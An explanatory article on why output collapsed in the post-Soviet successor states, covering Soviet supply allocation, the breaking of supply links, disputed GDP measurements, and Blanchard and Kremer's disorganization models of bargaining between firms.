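# The post-Soviet industrial collapse and the breakup of supply networks

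## How did Soviet factories depend on one another, and what cut the links?

From the late 1920s, the Soviet Union ran its industry by central planning, in which state bodies decided what each enterprise produced and which customers it supplied. When the union broke up at the end of 1991, its fifteen republics became separate countries, the successor states, and within a few years their factories lost many of their suppliers and customers. Blanchard and Kremer (1997) report in *Disorganization* that by 1996 official GDP in ten of these countries was less than half its 1989 level, though official figures miss unrecorded activity. Economists disagree about how much of the fall came from broken supply links.

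### Supply by allocation

Two state bodies did most of the matching between suppliers and buyers. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, worked with a ministry for each branch of industry, such as metallurgy or electronics, to set how much of each good the country would make. The ministries then divided the totals among their enterprises. Gossnab, the State Committee for Material and Technical Supply, decided who got the goods. *The Myth of Monopoly* (Brown, Ickes and Ryterman, 1993) reports that Gossnab picked each enterprise's trading partners, set the terms of delivery and arranged the transport.

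The director of a tractor works, for example, did not shop for the engines, tyres and sheet steel he needed. He received a target for tractors from his ministry and an allocation of engines from one particular plant and tyres from another, and the plan determined where his finished tractors went. Money would not have helped him much. *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), the summary of a study by the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD, describes a system in which the authorities fixed producer prices for long periods and banks lent enterprises whatever the plan required. Enterprises could not freely spend even their own deposits.

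Gossnab had to pair far too many enterprises to start over each year, so its planners relied on the previous pairings. Brown and colleagues point out that enterprises therefore stayed with their partners long after better ones had appeared. They also argue that enterprises were isolated deliberately, because one with its own trading contacts would have been harder to hold to the plan.

An economy's production network is the pattern of who supplies whom, and the Soviet one was built with little regard for the borders between republics. In 1988, every republic except Russia delivered between 31 and 67 percent of its net material product (the Soviet measure of national income) to the others. Some enterprises even had plants in more than one republic. A closure in one republic could therefore contribute to shortages far away. For example, cigarettes ran short when plants in Azerbaijan and Armenia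 that held a monopoly on glue and filters shut down, though the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD gave those closures as one cause among others.

Economists call the relation between the tractor works and its engine plant specific. Blanchard and Kremer define a relation between two firms as specific if the two together gain more from dealing with each other than with their next best partners. Specificity ranges from almost none, when ten plants make the same engine and the tractor works' director knows all ten, to very high, when only one plant makes an engine that fits his chassis and that plant has no other buyer.

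A firm could depend on a single supplier because no other plant made the part it needed, or because its director didn't know of one that did. Blanchard and Kremer allow for both, writing that for many inputs firms "had or knew of only one supplier". Brown and colleagues attribute the chains between Russian firms almost entirely to lack of knowledge about other suppliers and customers, rather than to specialised equipment. The distinction matters because finding an existing supplier ought to take less time than building a new one.

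### How many goods had a single producer?

Western and Soviet observers around 1990 generally believed that planners had built a few huge factories for each product. This belief rested on figures for how concentrated production was. *A Study of the Soviet Economy* (1991), the full report by the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD, gave the example of a class of metalworking presses divided into 38 product groups. Brown and colleagues quote its finding that in almost two-thirds of those groups, the largest enterprise made 75 percent or more of the output in 1988. They also cite a 1992 World Bank count, which found a single producer for 77 percent of the 7,664 product groups that Gossnab distributed. Gossnab itself counted about 2,000 enterprises that were each the country's only maker of some type of product.

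Brown and colleagues question what these numbers count, not whether they are accurate. Soviet planners had to give every enterprise exact targets, so they divided products into very narrow categories. In principle, one-centimetre and two-centimetre nails had separate targets. Enterprises specialised accordingly, since they had neither a reason nor the authority to branch out. With categories this narrow, many products had only one producer, even when a neighbouring factory could have made the same thing after changing its tooling.

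So the three economists instead used the 1989 Soviet industrial census to sort Russia's 21,391 civilian enterprises into the industry categories used in the United States. They found 43 categories with only one firm. These monopolies employed 0.2 percent of the civilian industrial workforce, and half of them had fewer than about 285 workers.

The paper's comparison with the United States is less one-sided than its title suggests. The four largest firms' share of an industry's employment is a common measure of concentration. Across 331 matching manufacturing industries, it averaged 69 percent in Russia and 36 percent in the United States, which seems to support the usual picture of Russian industry as highly concentrated. But many of the concentrated Russian industries were tiny. Among the largest quarter of Russian industries, which held almost 80 percent of the employment in the sample,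 the average was about 40 percent in both countries.

Russia did lack small firms. The average civilian manufacturing enterprise had 670 workers, compared with 70 in the United States. In farm machinery, the leading firms had similar shares of the industry in both countries, but Russia had 147 enterprises and the United States had 1,576.

The better count depends on the question. Brown and colleagues asked whether Russian firms could overcharge their customers once the state stopped setting prices, and for that purpose a plant that could switch to making a rival's product is a competitor. But a tractor factory whose engines have not arrived this month needs those engines now. The narrow product count is closer to its situation, though it exaggerates concentration whenever a slightly different part would do. The count by industry also covered only Russia, not the whole Soviet Union, and left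 out military plants. Including them would have lowered the measured concentration in goods that both sectors made. Brown and colleagues themselves expected concentrated industries that made parts and materials to become bottlenecks, with effects out of proportion to their small share of the economy.

They still thought that Russian firms had a limited choice of partners, because markets were split up by ministry and by region. In the autumn of 1992 they and their colleagues interviewed 75 firms across western Russia and found that directors were often unaware of alternative partners that the interviewers knew to exist. They call most of this evidence anecdotal, which is fair, since the interviews show that such directors were common but not how much output was lost as a result. Still, the two camps are closer than they look, because a director who knew of only one of five suppliers was in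 much the same position as a director with only one supplier, until he found the other four.

### Insurance against late deliveries

Planned deliveries were often late or never came. An enterprise that missed its target lost its bonuses and had little legal recourse against the supplier, so directors took precautions.

Soviet factories hoarded materials and employed a *tolkach* (roughly, a "pusher") to obtain inputs through unofficial channels. Most enterprises had one, according to Brown and colleagues, although the work was formally illegal. A good tolkach knew who had spare steel and what they wanted for it. Because he could not do business openly, his knowledge never became general market information that a newcomer could use.

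The most expensive precaution against unreliable supply was to make parts in-house. In September 1990 John Nellis of the World Bank interviewed officials at the Ministry of Electronics Industry in Moscow for the four organisations' study. According to his notes (Nellis 1990, in *USSR*), the ministry had more than 1,000 factories and institutes and 1.5 million employees, and had tried to guarantee its own supply of inputs because it could not rely on the planned ones. It had started making computers, for instance, to automate its own production lines, not to sell them. The officials admitted that the system had led managers to hoard, to understate what their plants could produce and to run up huge costs.

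Ministries did the same on a larger scale. Brown and colleagues repeat a story that the energy ministry shipped sawn wood thousands of kilometres from Siberia to its enterprises in the European part of the country, while the timber ministry shipped sawn wood the other way. Besides being wasteful, this practice meant that the country often had several producers of an important input, one for each ministry that used it, and that customers had no experience of buying from another ministry's producer.

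Such precautions suit an isolated shock, meaning a disruption that hits some firms, sectors or regions but leaves their possible replacements working. If the engine plant delivers a month late, the tractor works can draw on its stock, or its fixer can make a deal with a plant that has spare engines. Both remedies depend on the rest of the system working as usual.

### From weaker plans to separate currencies, 1988–93

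According to Blanchard and Kremer, the planner's power to compel delivery was the main thing that kept disputes from breaking up trade between factories that depended on each other. That power began to weaken well before the Soviet Union ended.

In 1988–89, under the Law on State Enterprises, part of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, "state orders" for specified quantities of goods replaced compulsory output targets, and enterprises could negotiate with one another over some of the rest. State orders still covered most industrial output. Gossnab, the state supply agency, went on allocating most materials, and the official price system stayed largely as it was. Enterprises thus had somewhat more freedom over their goods, but in most cases buyers could not offer a high enough price to persuade them to sell.

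By the autumn of 1990, the officials in charge could see that they were losing control. Nellis heard at the Ministry of Justice that there was a plan for 1991 but nobody knew whether or how it would be carried out. Electronics officials told him that supply, once stable, had become far more uncertain. But they had just explained that they made everything themselves because supply was unreliable, so it may have been less stable before than they suggested. State orders came with guaranteed inputs. They still made up about 75 percent of production in the average electronics firm, but that share was shrinking fast.

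Relations between the republics were also getting worse, and by December all fifteen had declared sovereignty or independence. As goods became scarce, republics grew unwilling to trade except by barter, and some set up border controls to keep food and other necessities from leaving. In October the Soviet president had complained in his reform guidelines that economic links were breaking, and the government told enterprises to keep their supply links stable through 1991. The IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD doubted that this instruction would have much effect because so many links had already broken.

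Soviet supply chains also ran into Eastern Europe through Comecon, the trade bloc of the Soviet Union and its allies. Leijonhufvud argues in *The Nature of the Depression in the Former Soviet Union* that this trade had rested more on Moscow's political dominance than on mutual gain, which would explain why it did not continue once that dominance ended. Soviet oil exports fell by nearly 20 percent in 1990, and the Comecon countries bore most of the cut. In January 1991 the members began trading at world prices in convertible currencies, which most of them were short of, and in June they dissolved the bloc.

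Leijonhufvud dates the disruption of trade between Soviet republics to early 1991. The republics' governments found that they could bargain effectively by threatening to withhold deliveries, because so many plants depended on one main supplier. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to end the union, and it ceased to exist later that month. After that, no authority could order a plant in one successor state to supply a plant in another.

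Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992. Suppliers could now set their own prices and refuse to deliver to buyers who would not pay them. Each state firm (one that had existed under central planning, even if it was later privatised) had to bargain with partners that Gossnab, the state supply agency, had chosen for it years before. It had little experience of bargaining and often had no alternative partners.

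The successor states at first kept using the Soviet rouble. Estonia introduced its own currency in June 1992, and most of the others had done so by the end of 1993. As a result, a delivery from one former republic to another now also required a payment between two monetary systems.

Leijonhufvud thinks the basic problem was the structure of Soviet industry, not politics. In his view, large plants tied to single partners would have been very hard to move to a market in any case, and the breakup made a bad situation much worse. The order of events partly supports him, since supply was already failing in 1990, before the union broke up. The later steps came too close together to tell how much each one added.

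Unlike the late deliveries of the planned era, these breaks in supply came close together. A simultaneous shock hits most linked firms at once, including those that could have replaced lost partners. The Soviet case fits this definition only loosely, because the links broke over about five years and some regions and industries suffered earlier than others. But by 1992, a tractor works that had lost its engine supplier was looking for a new one among plants that were themselves short of steel, castings and customers.

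## How far did output fall, and when did it return?

Output fell in all fifteen successor states in the early 1990s, though by very different amounts. Economists usually measure the fall with real GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. The table below compares seven successor states with Poland, a Comecon member that was never part of the Soviet Union.

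The Ukrainian figures come from *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Ukraine*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database. Its data come from the Penn World Table, a set of long-run national accounts compiled by economists at the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. FRED has matching series for Moldova, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and an older one for Georgia that ends in 2019. The Russian row uses IMF data from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for Russian Federation*, and the Latvian row uses World Bank data from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Latvia*. The Polish row is calculated from the annual growth rates in Åslund's *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2001). The starting year is 1990 for the successor states and 1989, the last year of communism, for Poland.

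| Country | Lowest year | Fall from starting year | First year back at starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1994 | 72% | 2019 |
| Moldova | 1999 | 66% | Not by 2023 |
| Ukraine | 1999 | 59% | Not by 2023 |
| Russia | 1998 | 43% | 2007 |
| Latvia (GDP per head) | 1993 | 41% | After 1999 |
| Kazakhstan | 1995 | 39% | After 1999 |
| Belarus | 1995 | 35% | 2003 |
| Poland | 1991 | 18% | 1996 |

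Ukraine and Moldova had still not recovered in the latest data. Ukraine came closest in 2008, when its GDP reached 75 percent of the 1990 level. GDP was at 63 percent in 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the war reduced it to 47 percent by 2023. Moldova was at 84 percent in 2021 and 81 percent in 2023. Total GDP understates the recovery in output per person when a population is shrinking, but an article in The Jordan Times reports that GDP per head in the hardest-hit countries was also below its late socialist level after 30 years, and gives Moldova as the best example.

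Measuring from 1990 slightly understates the falls, because output was already dropping that year, by 4 percent in Russia and 12 percent in Georgia. World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Russian Federation* go back to 1989. They show that GDP per head fell 44 percent by 1998 and returned to its 1989 level in 2007, the same year as in the table.

Popov and Sundaram (2017), in *Post-Soviet Russian economic collapse*, compare Russia's fall in output with the Great Depression. Western countries lost about 30 percent of GDP on average between 1929 and 1933 and returned to their earlier level by the end of the decade. Russia lost more and took about twice as long to recover.

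### Russian industry by branch

Industry shrank more than the economy as a whole. Russian GDP fell by 37 percent between 1991 and 1996. Over the same years, according to the official statistics that Åslund cites, output fell by 84 percent in light industry (mainly textiles, clothing and shoes), 57 percent in civilian machine-building and 44 percent in food processing.

Producers of raw materials had an easier time. Åslund reports that exports of raw materials and intermediate goods such as metals grew and led the recovery in most of the region. But these exports could grow even without a rise in production, because Russian factories were buying less fuel and metal, which left more of both to sell abroad.

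An early official count showed an even larger fall for industry as a whole. The Moscow Times' *Output Half of 1991*, a news report on Russian Economics Ministry figures, put output at the end of 1994 at less than 45 percent of its 1991 level. That looks too low, because the report also gives falls of 16 percent for 1993 and 21 percent for 1994, which together make about a third. To end below 45 percent, industry would also have had to lose almost a third of its output in 1992, when GDP fell by less than 15 percent.

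The ministry's GDP figures also overstated the decline. The Moscow Times reported falls of 12 percent for 1993 and 15 percent for 1994, but FRED now lists falls of 9 and 13 percent. Revisions elsewhere were much larger. In 1999, Lithuania's statisticians cut the country's recorded fall between 1989 and 1993 from 63 percent to 40 percent.

Such revisions also weaken Blanchard and Kremer's count of ten countries with GDP below half its 1989 level, because that count uses estimates published in 1996. Åslund reprints official growth rates from a 2000 report by the EBRD, a development bank for the region. Those rates put only six countries below half: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova, Tajikistan and Ukraine. All but Ukraine had been through armed conflict. Latvia and Kyrgyzstan were just above half.

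### Using electricity to find unrecorded output

Even revised figures miss unreported production. Under central planning, managers exaggerated their output because their bonuses depended on it. Åslund thinks this added about 5 percent to reported Soviet GDP. After 1991, owners instead hid output to avoid taxes, and statistical offices failed to keep track of the many new firms. Blanchard and Kremer accept that the official decline reflects "in large part" a move into unreported work.

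Electricity use offers a check, since a workshop that hides its sales from the tax office still needs power. The economists Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda assumed that total output, recorded and unrecorded, moves roughly in step with electricity consumption. A 1997 paper by Simon Johnson, Kaufmann and Andrei Shleifer used the same approach, and Åslund reprints its results. The Russian calculation works like this:

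1. Set recorded output in 1989 at 100, and assume that another 12 percent of the total went unrecorded. Total output was then 100 ÷ 0.88, or about 114.
2. Electricity use implies that by 1995 the total had dropped to 74 percent of that, or about 84.
3. Recorded output in 1995 was 49, according to the official figures of the time.
4. The difference of 35 is the unrecorded part, about 42 percent of the total.

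On this estimate, Russian output fell by 26 percent between 1989 and 1995, about half the official fall. The assumed starting share of 12 percent, which the method uses for every Soviet republic, looks arbitrary but matters little here, because the 26 percent figure depends only on electricity. A different share would change only how the total divides between recorded and unrecorded output.

Kaufmann and Kaliberda estimated that output in the successor states as a whole fell 35 percent between 1989 and 1994, according to Blanchard and Kremer. The later paper gives a fall of 36 percent for eight of the countries up to 1995, compared with 54 percent in the official figures. The two estimates are close, but they share a method and an author, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

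Estimating output from electricity use goes wrong when the two stop moving together. An idle factory still uses heat and light, and Åslund notes that energy use per unit of output at first rose everywhere because enterprises were under little pressure to save energy. Electricity use then falls less than output, and the method counts the difference as hidden production that never took place. The method can also underestimate output. If people leave an aluminium smelter to sell clothes at a market, electricity use falls much more than the value of what they produce.

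Some of the data are also poor or missing. Armenia had severe power cuts, Kyrgyzstan replaced imported fuel with its own electricity, and Tajikistan and Turkmenistan had no usable statistics on power consumption. In Estonia the estimated unrecorded share dropped from 25 percent to 12 percent in a single year, and Åslund used the previous year's figure because he thought the implied fall in total output made no sense. He acknowledges that other economists dispute the estimates but says alternative ones give a similar picture.

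### The case that the collapse was a myth

Åslund, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, did much more than add unrecorded firms to the output figures, which he revised in four steps. He argued that the region stagnated in the first half of the 1990s and that bad statistics had created the appearance of a universal collapse.

One adjustment to the measured fall in output is to start in 1991 instead of 1989, on the grounds that a fall under communism cannot have been caused by leaving it. Another is to add unrecorded output, estimated from electricity use.

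In the third step, Åslund removes worthless goods from the starting figure. In his example, Soviet fishermen caught good fresh fish, which factories turned into tins that were often inedible. Accountants counted the canning as an addition to national income, though it had destroyed most of the value of the fish. Åslund calls this "value detraction", a term from the economist Ronald McKinnon, and thinks it made up around 20 percent of GDP in most communist countries. Nobody could measure it directly, so he uses the decline in industry's share of GDP as a stand-in. In Russia that share fell from 48 to 39 percent, so he takes 9 percent off Russia's 1991 GDP.

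Åslund's last step is to subtract the benefit of cheap energy from the starting GDP of the republics that bought it. Russia, Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan sold fuel to the other republics for less than the world price, which raised the buyers' recorded GDP. By the estimates he uses, the gain in 1990 was worth 16 percent of GDP to Moldova and 11 percent to Latvia.

Official figures put Russia's GDP in 1995 at 60 percent of its 1989 level. Measuring from 1991 instead raises this to 65 percent, then adding unrecorded output raises it to 86 percent, and finally deducting worthless goods raises it to 94 percent. The next table compares his final results with the official figures and the electricity estimates, all of which he reports.

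| Country | Official GDP in 1995 (1989 = 100) | Electricity estimate for 1995 (1989 = 100) | Åslund's final figure for 1995 (1991 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60 | 74 | 94 |
| Kazakhstan | 61 | 62 | 97 |
| Belarus | 63 | 61 | 78 |
| Ukraine | 46 | 67 | 85 |
| Moldova | 38 | 59 | 65 |
| Georgia | 24 | 38 | 78 |
| Poland (1989 = 100 throughout) | 99 | 95 | 120 |

Evidence from East Germany gives his argument some support. A West Berlin institute had long put East German GDP per head at about 60 percent of the West German level, but after the Berlin Wall fell, East German productivity turned out to be barely 30 percent of West Germany's. If a respected institute could be that wrong about the most closely watched communist economy, the Soviet starting figures may well have been too high.

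But the second step counts some output twice, as his own tables show. The electricity estimates date from 1997 and measure the gap between total output and the official figures of that time. Statisticians later revised the official figures upwards, partly, Åslund says, by including firms they had missed. He applies the old gap, which already covers some of those firms, to the new figures. In Kazakhstan the official figure for 1995 rose from 47 to 61 percent of the 1989 level, almost matching the electricity estimate of 62. Adding the old gap again would put total output at 81 percent instead of 62. The same calculation for Russia gives 91 percent instead of 74.

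The third step is doubtful too. Industry's share of GDP falls when factories stop making useless goods, but it also falls when a useful factory closes for lack of parts. In Georgia the share halved during civil war, and the method counts the whole decline as waste removed. Bulgaria's result was so odd that Åslund dropped it.

The other two steps mostly change what is being measured rather than correct the estimate. Supply links were already breaking in 1990 and 1991, so any estimate of how that affected output has to include those years. Latvia also lost its cheap fuel. Åslund agrees that such losses were real but regards them as a consequence of independence, separate from the change of economic system.

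His comparison also stops in 1995, when the electricity estimates end. Ukraine's official GDP then fell another 15 percent before reaching its low in 1999.

Few later writers have adopted Åslund's revised figures, and the databases behind the first table still show falls of a third to almost three-quarters. Popov and Sundaram put Russia's loss between 1989 and 1998 at 45 percent. They agree with Åslund that Soviet industry was too large, too military and badly distorted, but they treat the collapse as real and think these distortions help explain why output fell so far. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a loss, since closing a tank factory reduces output even if civilians had no use for the tanks. Åslund estimates that the Soviet Union spent about a quarter of its GDP on the military and that Russia soon cut this to about 3 percent, which suggests that living standards fell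 less than production did.

### What every method agrees on

In all three columns of the second table, 1995 output in each of the six successor states is below its starting level, although on Åslund's figures the gap for Russia and Kazakhstan is too small to mean much. In all three, Poland did better than any of the six, and Moldova lost at least a third of its output. Nobody disputes that Russian factories made far fewer machines and clothes in 1996 than in 1991, though Åslund doubts that the missing goods were worth having.

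The ranking of the countries is much less certain. Belarus, which reformed least, has the highest official figure of the six for 1995, but it is well behind Russia on the other two measures. Recovery dates are uncertain too. Åslund suspects that much of Georgia's growth in 1996 and 1997 came from statisticians finding businesses that already existed, which would make the recovery look faster than it was. Counting worthless goods in the starting figure would have the opposite effect.

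Russia's output seems to have fallen by between a quarter and two-fifths from 1989 to 1995. The lower figure is based on electricity use and is probably too small, because idle plants kept using power. The higher one is the revised official figure, which still missed some private firms.

### The rise in deaths

Russia's death rate rose from about 1 percent of the population a year in the 1980s to more than 1.5 percent in 1994, which Popov and Sundaram equate to over 700,000 additional deaths a year. Male life expectancy dropped from 64.4 years in 1989 to 57.3 in 1994. These deaths don't measure the harm done by lost output, because male life expectancy had recovered to 61.3 years by 1998, when Russian GDP was at its lowest. A statistical study that Åslund cites also found no social or economic cause that accounted for the decline. Cheaper vodka explained part of it, and Åslund thinks psychological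 shock probably explained most of the rest.

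## How can a few missing suppliers stop a whole industry?

The collapse puzzled economists because most of the factories, machines and workers were still there. Soviet prices had been badly distorted, so standard theory predicted that freeing them would move resources to better uses and raise output. Blanchard and Kremer attribute the fall in output to what they call disorganization, in which production breaks down because firms tied to particular partners have to bargain with them and no planner can make them deliver.

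A tractor factory that has every part except engines can't make tractors. That physical constraint is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the engines stop coming. If a tractor is worth more than anything else the suppliers could do with their materials, some set of prices would leave every firm better off than if production stopped. Blanchard and Kremer built three small models in which the firms fail to agree on such prices. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.

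### A chain of firms that bargain after producing

In the first model, each firm in a chain sells to the next. Suppose iron ore goes from a mine to a steel mill, then to a forge, a gear plant, an engine plant and finally a tractor works, which sells the tractor for 100. Each firm knows only the partners that the planners gave it, and half-finished goods are worthless outside the chain. The firms cannot sign binding contracts in advance, so each one has to buy its input and process it before it can settle a price with the next.

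The prices follow from working backwards from the end of the chain:

1. The engine plant and the tractor works bargain over a finished engine. If they agree, they have 100 to share, and if they don't, the engine is scrap. They split the 100 equally, so the engine plant gets 50.
2. The gear plant and the engine plant both know that the gears will bring in 50. They split that too, and the gear plant gets 25.
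3. By the same reasoning, the forge gets 12.50 and the steel mill 6.25.
4. The steel mill offers the mine half of its 6.25, or about 3.

The ore and the goods made from it are sold five times on the way to a finished tractor worth 100, and each sale halves the share that reaches the mine. With n sales, the mine gets (1/2)^n of the final value, which is about 3 percent when n is 5. If a foreign trader offers the mine 10 for its ore, the mine accepts, because it would get only about 3 from the tractor. The other five firms then stop, and output falls from 100 to 10.

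In Blanchard and Kremer's model, a chain of n steps breaks when a supplier's outside offer exceeds (1/2)^n. The steel mill in this example could match a somewhat higher offer, up to the 6.25 it receives, by giving up its own share. In both cases each additional step halves the limit, so even a very poor outside offer can break a long chain.

This is a case of the hold-up problem, in which the only buyer of a specialised good can force the seller to accept a low price once the seller has paid to make it. When the engine plant negotiates with the tractor works, it has already paid 25 for gears and done its own work, and these sunk costs give it no bargaining power. It can therefore offer less to the gear plant, which can then offer less to the forge. Caballero and Hammour point out in *The "Fundamental Transformation" in Macroeconomics* that specificity alone only makes an investment hard to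 reverse. It becomes a much larger problem when the partners also have trouble writing contracts.

The mine left only because it had a better offer and was free to take it. The chain would have kept running if a planner could still order the mine to deliver, or if the mine had signed an enforceable contract before production. With either one, the chain would survive any outside offer below 100.

The result depends above all on the assumption that half-finished goods have no other use, which Blanchard and Kremer discuss only in a footnote. Suppose the ore and every half-finished good could each be sold outside the chain for 40. The engine plant could then get 40 elsewhere, so it receives that plus half of the remaining 60, or 70 in all. The same calculation gives the gear plant 55, the forge 47.50, the steel mill about 44 and the mine about 42. The mine earns slightly more inside the chain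 than outside it, so it keeps delivering. If the ore alone had been worth 40 elsewhere, the chain would have stopped.

The model therefore applies much better to a part with one use, such as a gearbox casting that fits only one tractor, than to coal or sheet steel, which many different buyers can use. It also depends on how the firms split the gains. If each seller got 80 percent instead of half, the mine's share would be 33 percent. Ickes (2003) argues in *Lecture Note on Disorganization* that a raw materials producer with market power would get a larger share, which would make the chain more likely to survive.

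### A buyer that cannot see its suppliers' other offers

In the second model, a state firm buys from several suppliers and needs all of their inputs. Suppose a tractor factory needs four inputs, each from a different supplier. It produces four units of output, one per input, if it gets all four, and nothing if any are missing.

Each supplier could also use its goods elsewhere, for example by selling them abroad. The value of this outside use is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, C, and only the supplier knows it. The tractor works offers a single price, and if even one supplier refuses, all four fall back on their outside uses.

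A higher price makes it more likely that all four suppliers accept but leaves the tractor works with less profit. If C is 1, a supplier accepts a price of 0.8 with probability 0.8, and all four accept with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. The table compares some prices.

| Price offered | Chance that all four accept | Profit per input if they do | Expected profit per input | Expected total output per input |
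|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The tractor works offers 0.8 because it earns most at that price. In general, the price is the smaller of C and n/(n+1), where n is the number of suppliers. When outside uses are poor enough that C is below 0.8, the tractor works pays C and every supplier accepts.

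The last column counts both the tractors and what the suppliers produce elsewhere. At a price of 0.8, the tractor works runs in 41 percent of cases and produces 1 per input. In the other 59 percent, the suppliers produce an average of about 0.57 each elsewhere, so total output averages about 0.75 per input. The efficient level is 1, because no supplier has an outside use worth more than that. Output is therefore about a quarter below the efficient level, even though each firm did the best it could with what it knew.

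In this example, output starts to fall when C rises above 0.8 and returns to its old level only when C reaches about 2. Better opportunities outside the state firms therefore reduce output at first and raise it only later. With very many suppliers, output drops by half as soon as C passes 1, because at least one supplier is then almost certain to have a better offer. When that supplier leaves, all the others turn to outside uses worth half as much on average.

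Ickes argues that a buyer can't simply pay each supplier exactly what it could earn elsewhere, because the buyer has no way to check what a supplier says it could earn. He attributes the suggestion to the economist Gérard Roland. Blanchard and Kremer cite work by the game theorists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, which implies that no payment scheme solves the problem when there are many suppliers. One supplier's claim would then hardly ever decide whether the firm runs, so every supplier would make a high claim if that brought a higher payment.

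That result holds only if suppliers are free to refuse. When C is just above 1, even a small fine for not delivering would keep the tractor works running, which would nearly always be better. Blanchard and Kremer think China, where the state kept delivery quotas, may have avoided the collapse partly for this reason.

Production can also fail when suppliers have no outside opportunities. Blanchard and Kremer show this by reversing the roles, so that the suppliers set the prices and only the state firm knows what its product is worth. The suppliers have no other use for their goods, so production should always go ahead. But with n suppliers, it goes ahead with a probability of only 1/(n+1), which is one half with one supplier and one fifth with four. Each supplier asks for a high price without considering that this also puts the other suppliers' sales at risk. Officials who each sell a permit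 that the firm needs can stop production in the same way.

Blanchard and Kremer acknowledge that the second model treats the growth of private business only as a source of better offers for existing suppliers. New private firms can also become suppliers, which makes buyers less dependent on any one supplier. Blanchard and Kremer expect this effect to come later, because new firms take time to set up.

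### Leaving because others might leave

The third model is about timing. Blanchard and Kremer describe it in terms of a state firm's key workers, such as the engineers who know how the machines run, but it also applies to suppliers. If all the workers stay, each produces 1. If any worker leaves, the firm has to hire a less capable replacement, and output drops to 0.2 for every worker. The firm pays each worker the average output. Each worker also has an outside offer between 0 and C, and has to accept or reject it before knowing what the others have decided.

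Suppose there are five key workers and the best possible outside offer is 0.7. If the workers expect one another to stay, each can count on earning 1, so everyone stays. If they expect somebody to leave, each can count on only 0.2, so nearly anyone with a better offer takes it. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no worker could do better by changing only their own decision. A firm can therefore fail just because its staff expect it to. Both outcomes would still be possible if every worker had an offer of 0.5 and they all knew it, so the failure doesn't depend on hidden information.

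The workers could agree to stay, which would leave them all better off. But a little doubt can undo such an agreement when many people have to keep it. If each of 30 key workers has a 5 percent chance of leaving for no good reason, the chance that the other 29 all stay is only 23 percent. Staying is then worth 0.38 on average, so a sensible worker with an offer of 0.5 leaves.

When C rises above 1, somebody may have a good reason to leave. Suppose that C is 1.01 and there are three workers. Each has only a 1 percent chance of an offer better than 1, but the reasoning unravels:

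1. At first, a worker would leave only for an offer above 1. The chance that both of the others stay is 98 percent, which makes staying worth 0.98.
2. Any offer above 0.98 is now worth taking. The others reason the same way, so the chance that they both stay falls to 95 percent, and staying is worth 0.96.
3. Further rounds bring the value of staying down to 0.92, 0.87 and 0.79, until it settles at about 0.25.

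By then the chance that all three stay is below 2 percent, and the firm's expected output per worker is 0.21, barely more than it would get with replacements. With two workers, the unraveling stops early, at 0.96, and expected output is about 0.93 (Blanchard and Kremer report 0.92). These figures exclude what the departed workers produce elsewhere, so the loss to the whole economy is smaller.

The large drop from 0.93 to 0.21 after adding one worker depends on the chosen numbers. If replacements produced 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same formula would give 0.83 for three workers, though it would still fall to 0.52 for five. Timing is just as important. When workers can see what the others have done before they choose, output stays close to 0.98 with two or three workers. The model fits best where replacements are poor and people have to commit early.

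Suppliers are in the same position as the workers when they get paid only if the customer finishes and sells its product. Each supplier has to worry about whether all the others will deliver. Blanchard and Kremer mention anecdotal evidence that Russian suppliers were often very reluctant to deliver to state firms because it was so hard to get paid. Ickes asks why the suppliers didn't demand payment in advance. Blanchard and Kremer answer that the customers had no money.

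### Why market economies cope better

Western products are at least as complex as Soviet ones were, and Western firms also depend on specialised suppliers. Blanchard and Kremer describe five things that protect these firms, and argue that the successor states had too little of each.

If a buyer can choose among several suppliers, no single supplier can stop its production or hold out for a very high price. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) find in a theoretical model that competition can remove the bargaining problem if new suppliers can enter cheaply enough. Having alternatives also helps when a disruption is limited to one region. Korovkin, Makarin and Miyauchi (2024) used railway shipment records to show that Ukrainian firms with suppliers in the areas hit by conflict in 2014 took on more suppliers in peaceful areas, although their output still fell.

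State firms often had no other supplier to turn to, and new suppliers took time to set up. Output did not collapse in sectors where new firms could open quickly, such as retail. Foreign suppliers could have filled some of the gaps, which was one argument for Poland's decision to open up to imports in 1990. Finding existing suppliers was still a problem in 1994, when a factory director in the Russian city of Voronezh told Ickes and a colleague that he had searched the whole country for months for a supplier of one input before hearing by chance, at a party, of one across the street from his factory.

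Binding contracts signed before production are another protection. They would remove the hold-up problem in the first model, but only if courts could enforce them and firms had assets to seize. Blanchard and Kremer thought that Russia's legal system was too weak, and that many of its firms had too few assets, for such contracts to work.

Surveys of Russian firms give mixed evidence on how useful the courts were. Hendley, Ickes and colleagues, in *Observations on the Use of Law by Russian Enterprises*, questioned 60 officials at 15 enterprises in 1996 and found that they made little use of the law and thought legal institutions ineffective. But Hendley, in *Making Sense of Business Litigation in Russia*, reports that over 70 percent of more than 300 enterprises surveyed in 1997 had filed a lawsuit in the past year. The second sample is much larger, but the filing rate doesn't show how often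 firms got paid. Both surveys also took place several years after Russia freed prices, so they provide little evidence of what a court could have done for a supplier in 1992.

Courts seem to matter most for dealings between strangers. In *Courts and Relational Contracts*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2001) found that firms in post-communist countries trusted new customers more if they believed the courts worked. Effective courts also encouraged firms to try new suppliers, which would have been especially useful to a state firm that had just lost a partner.

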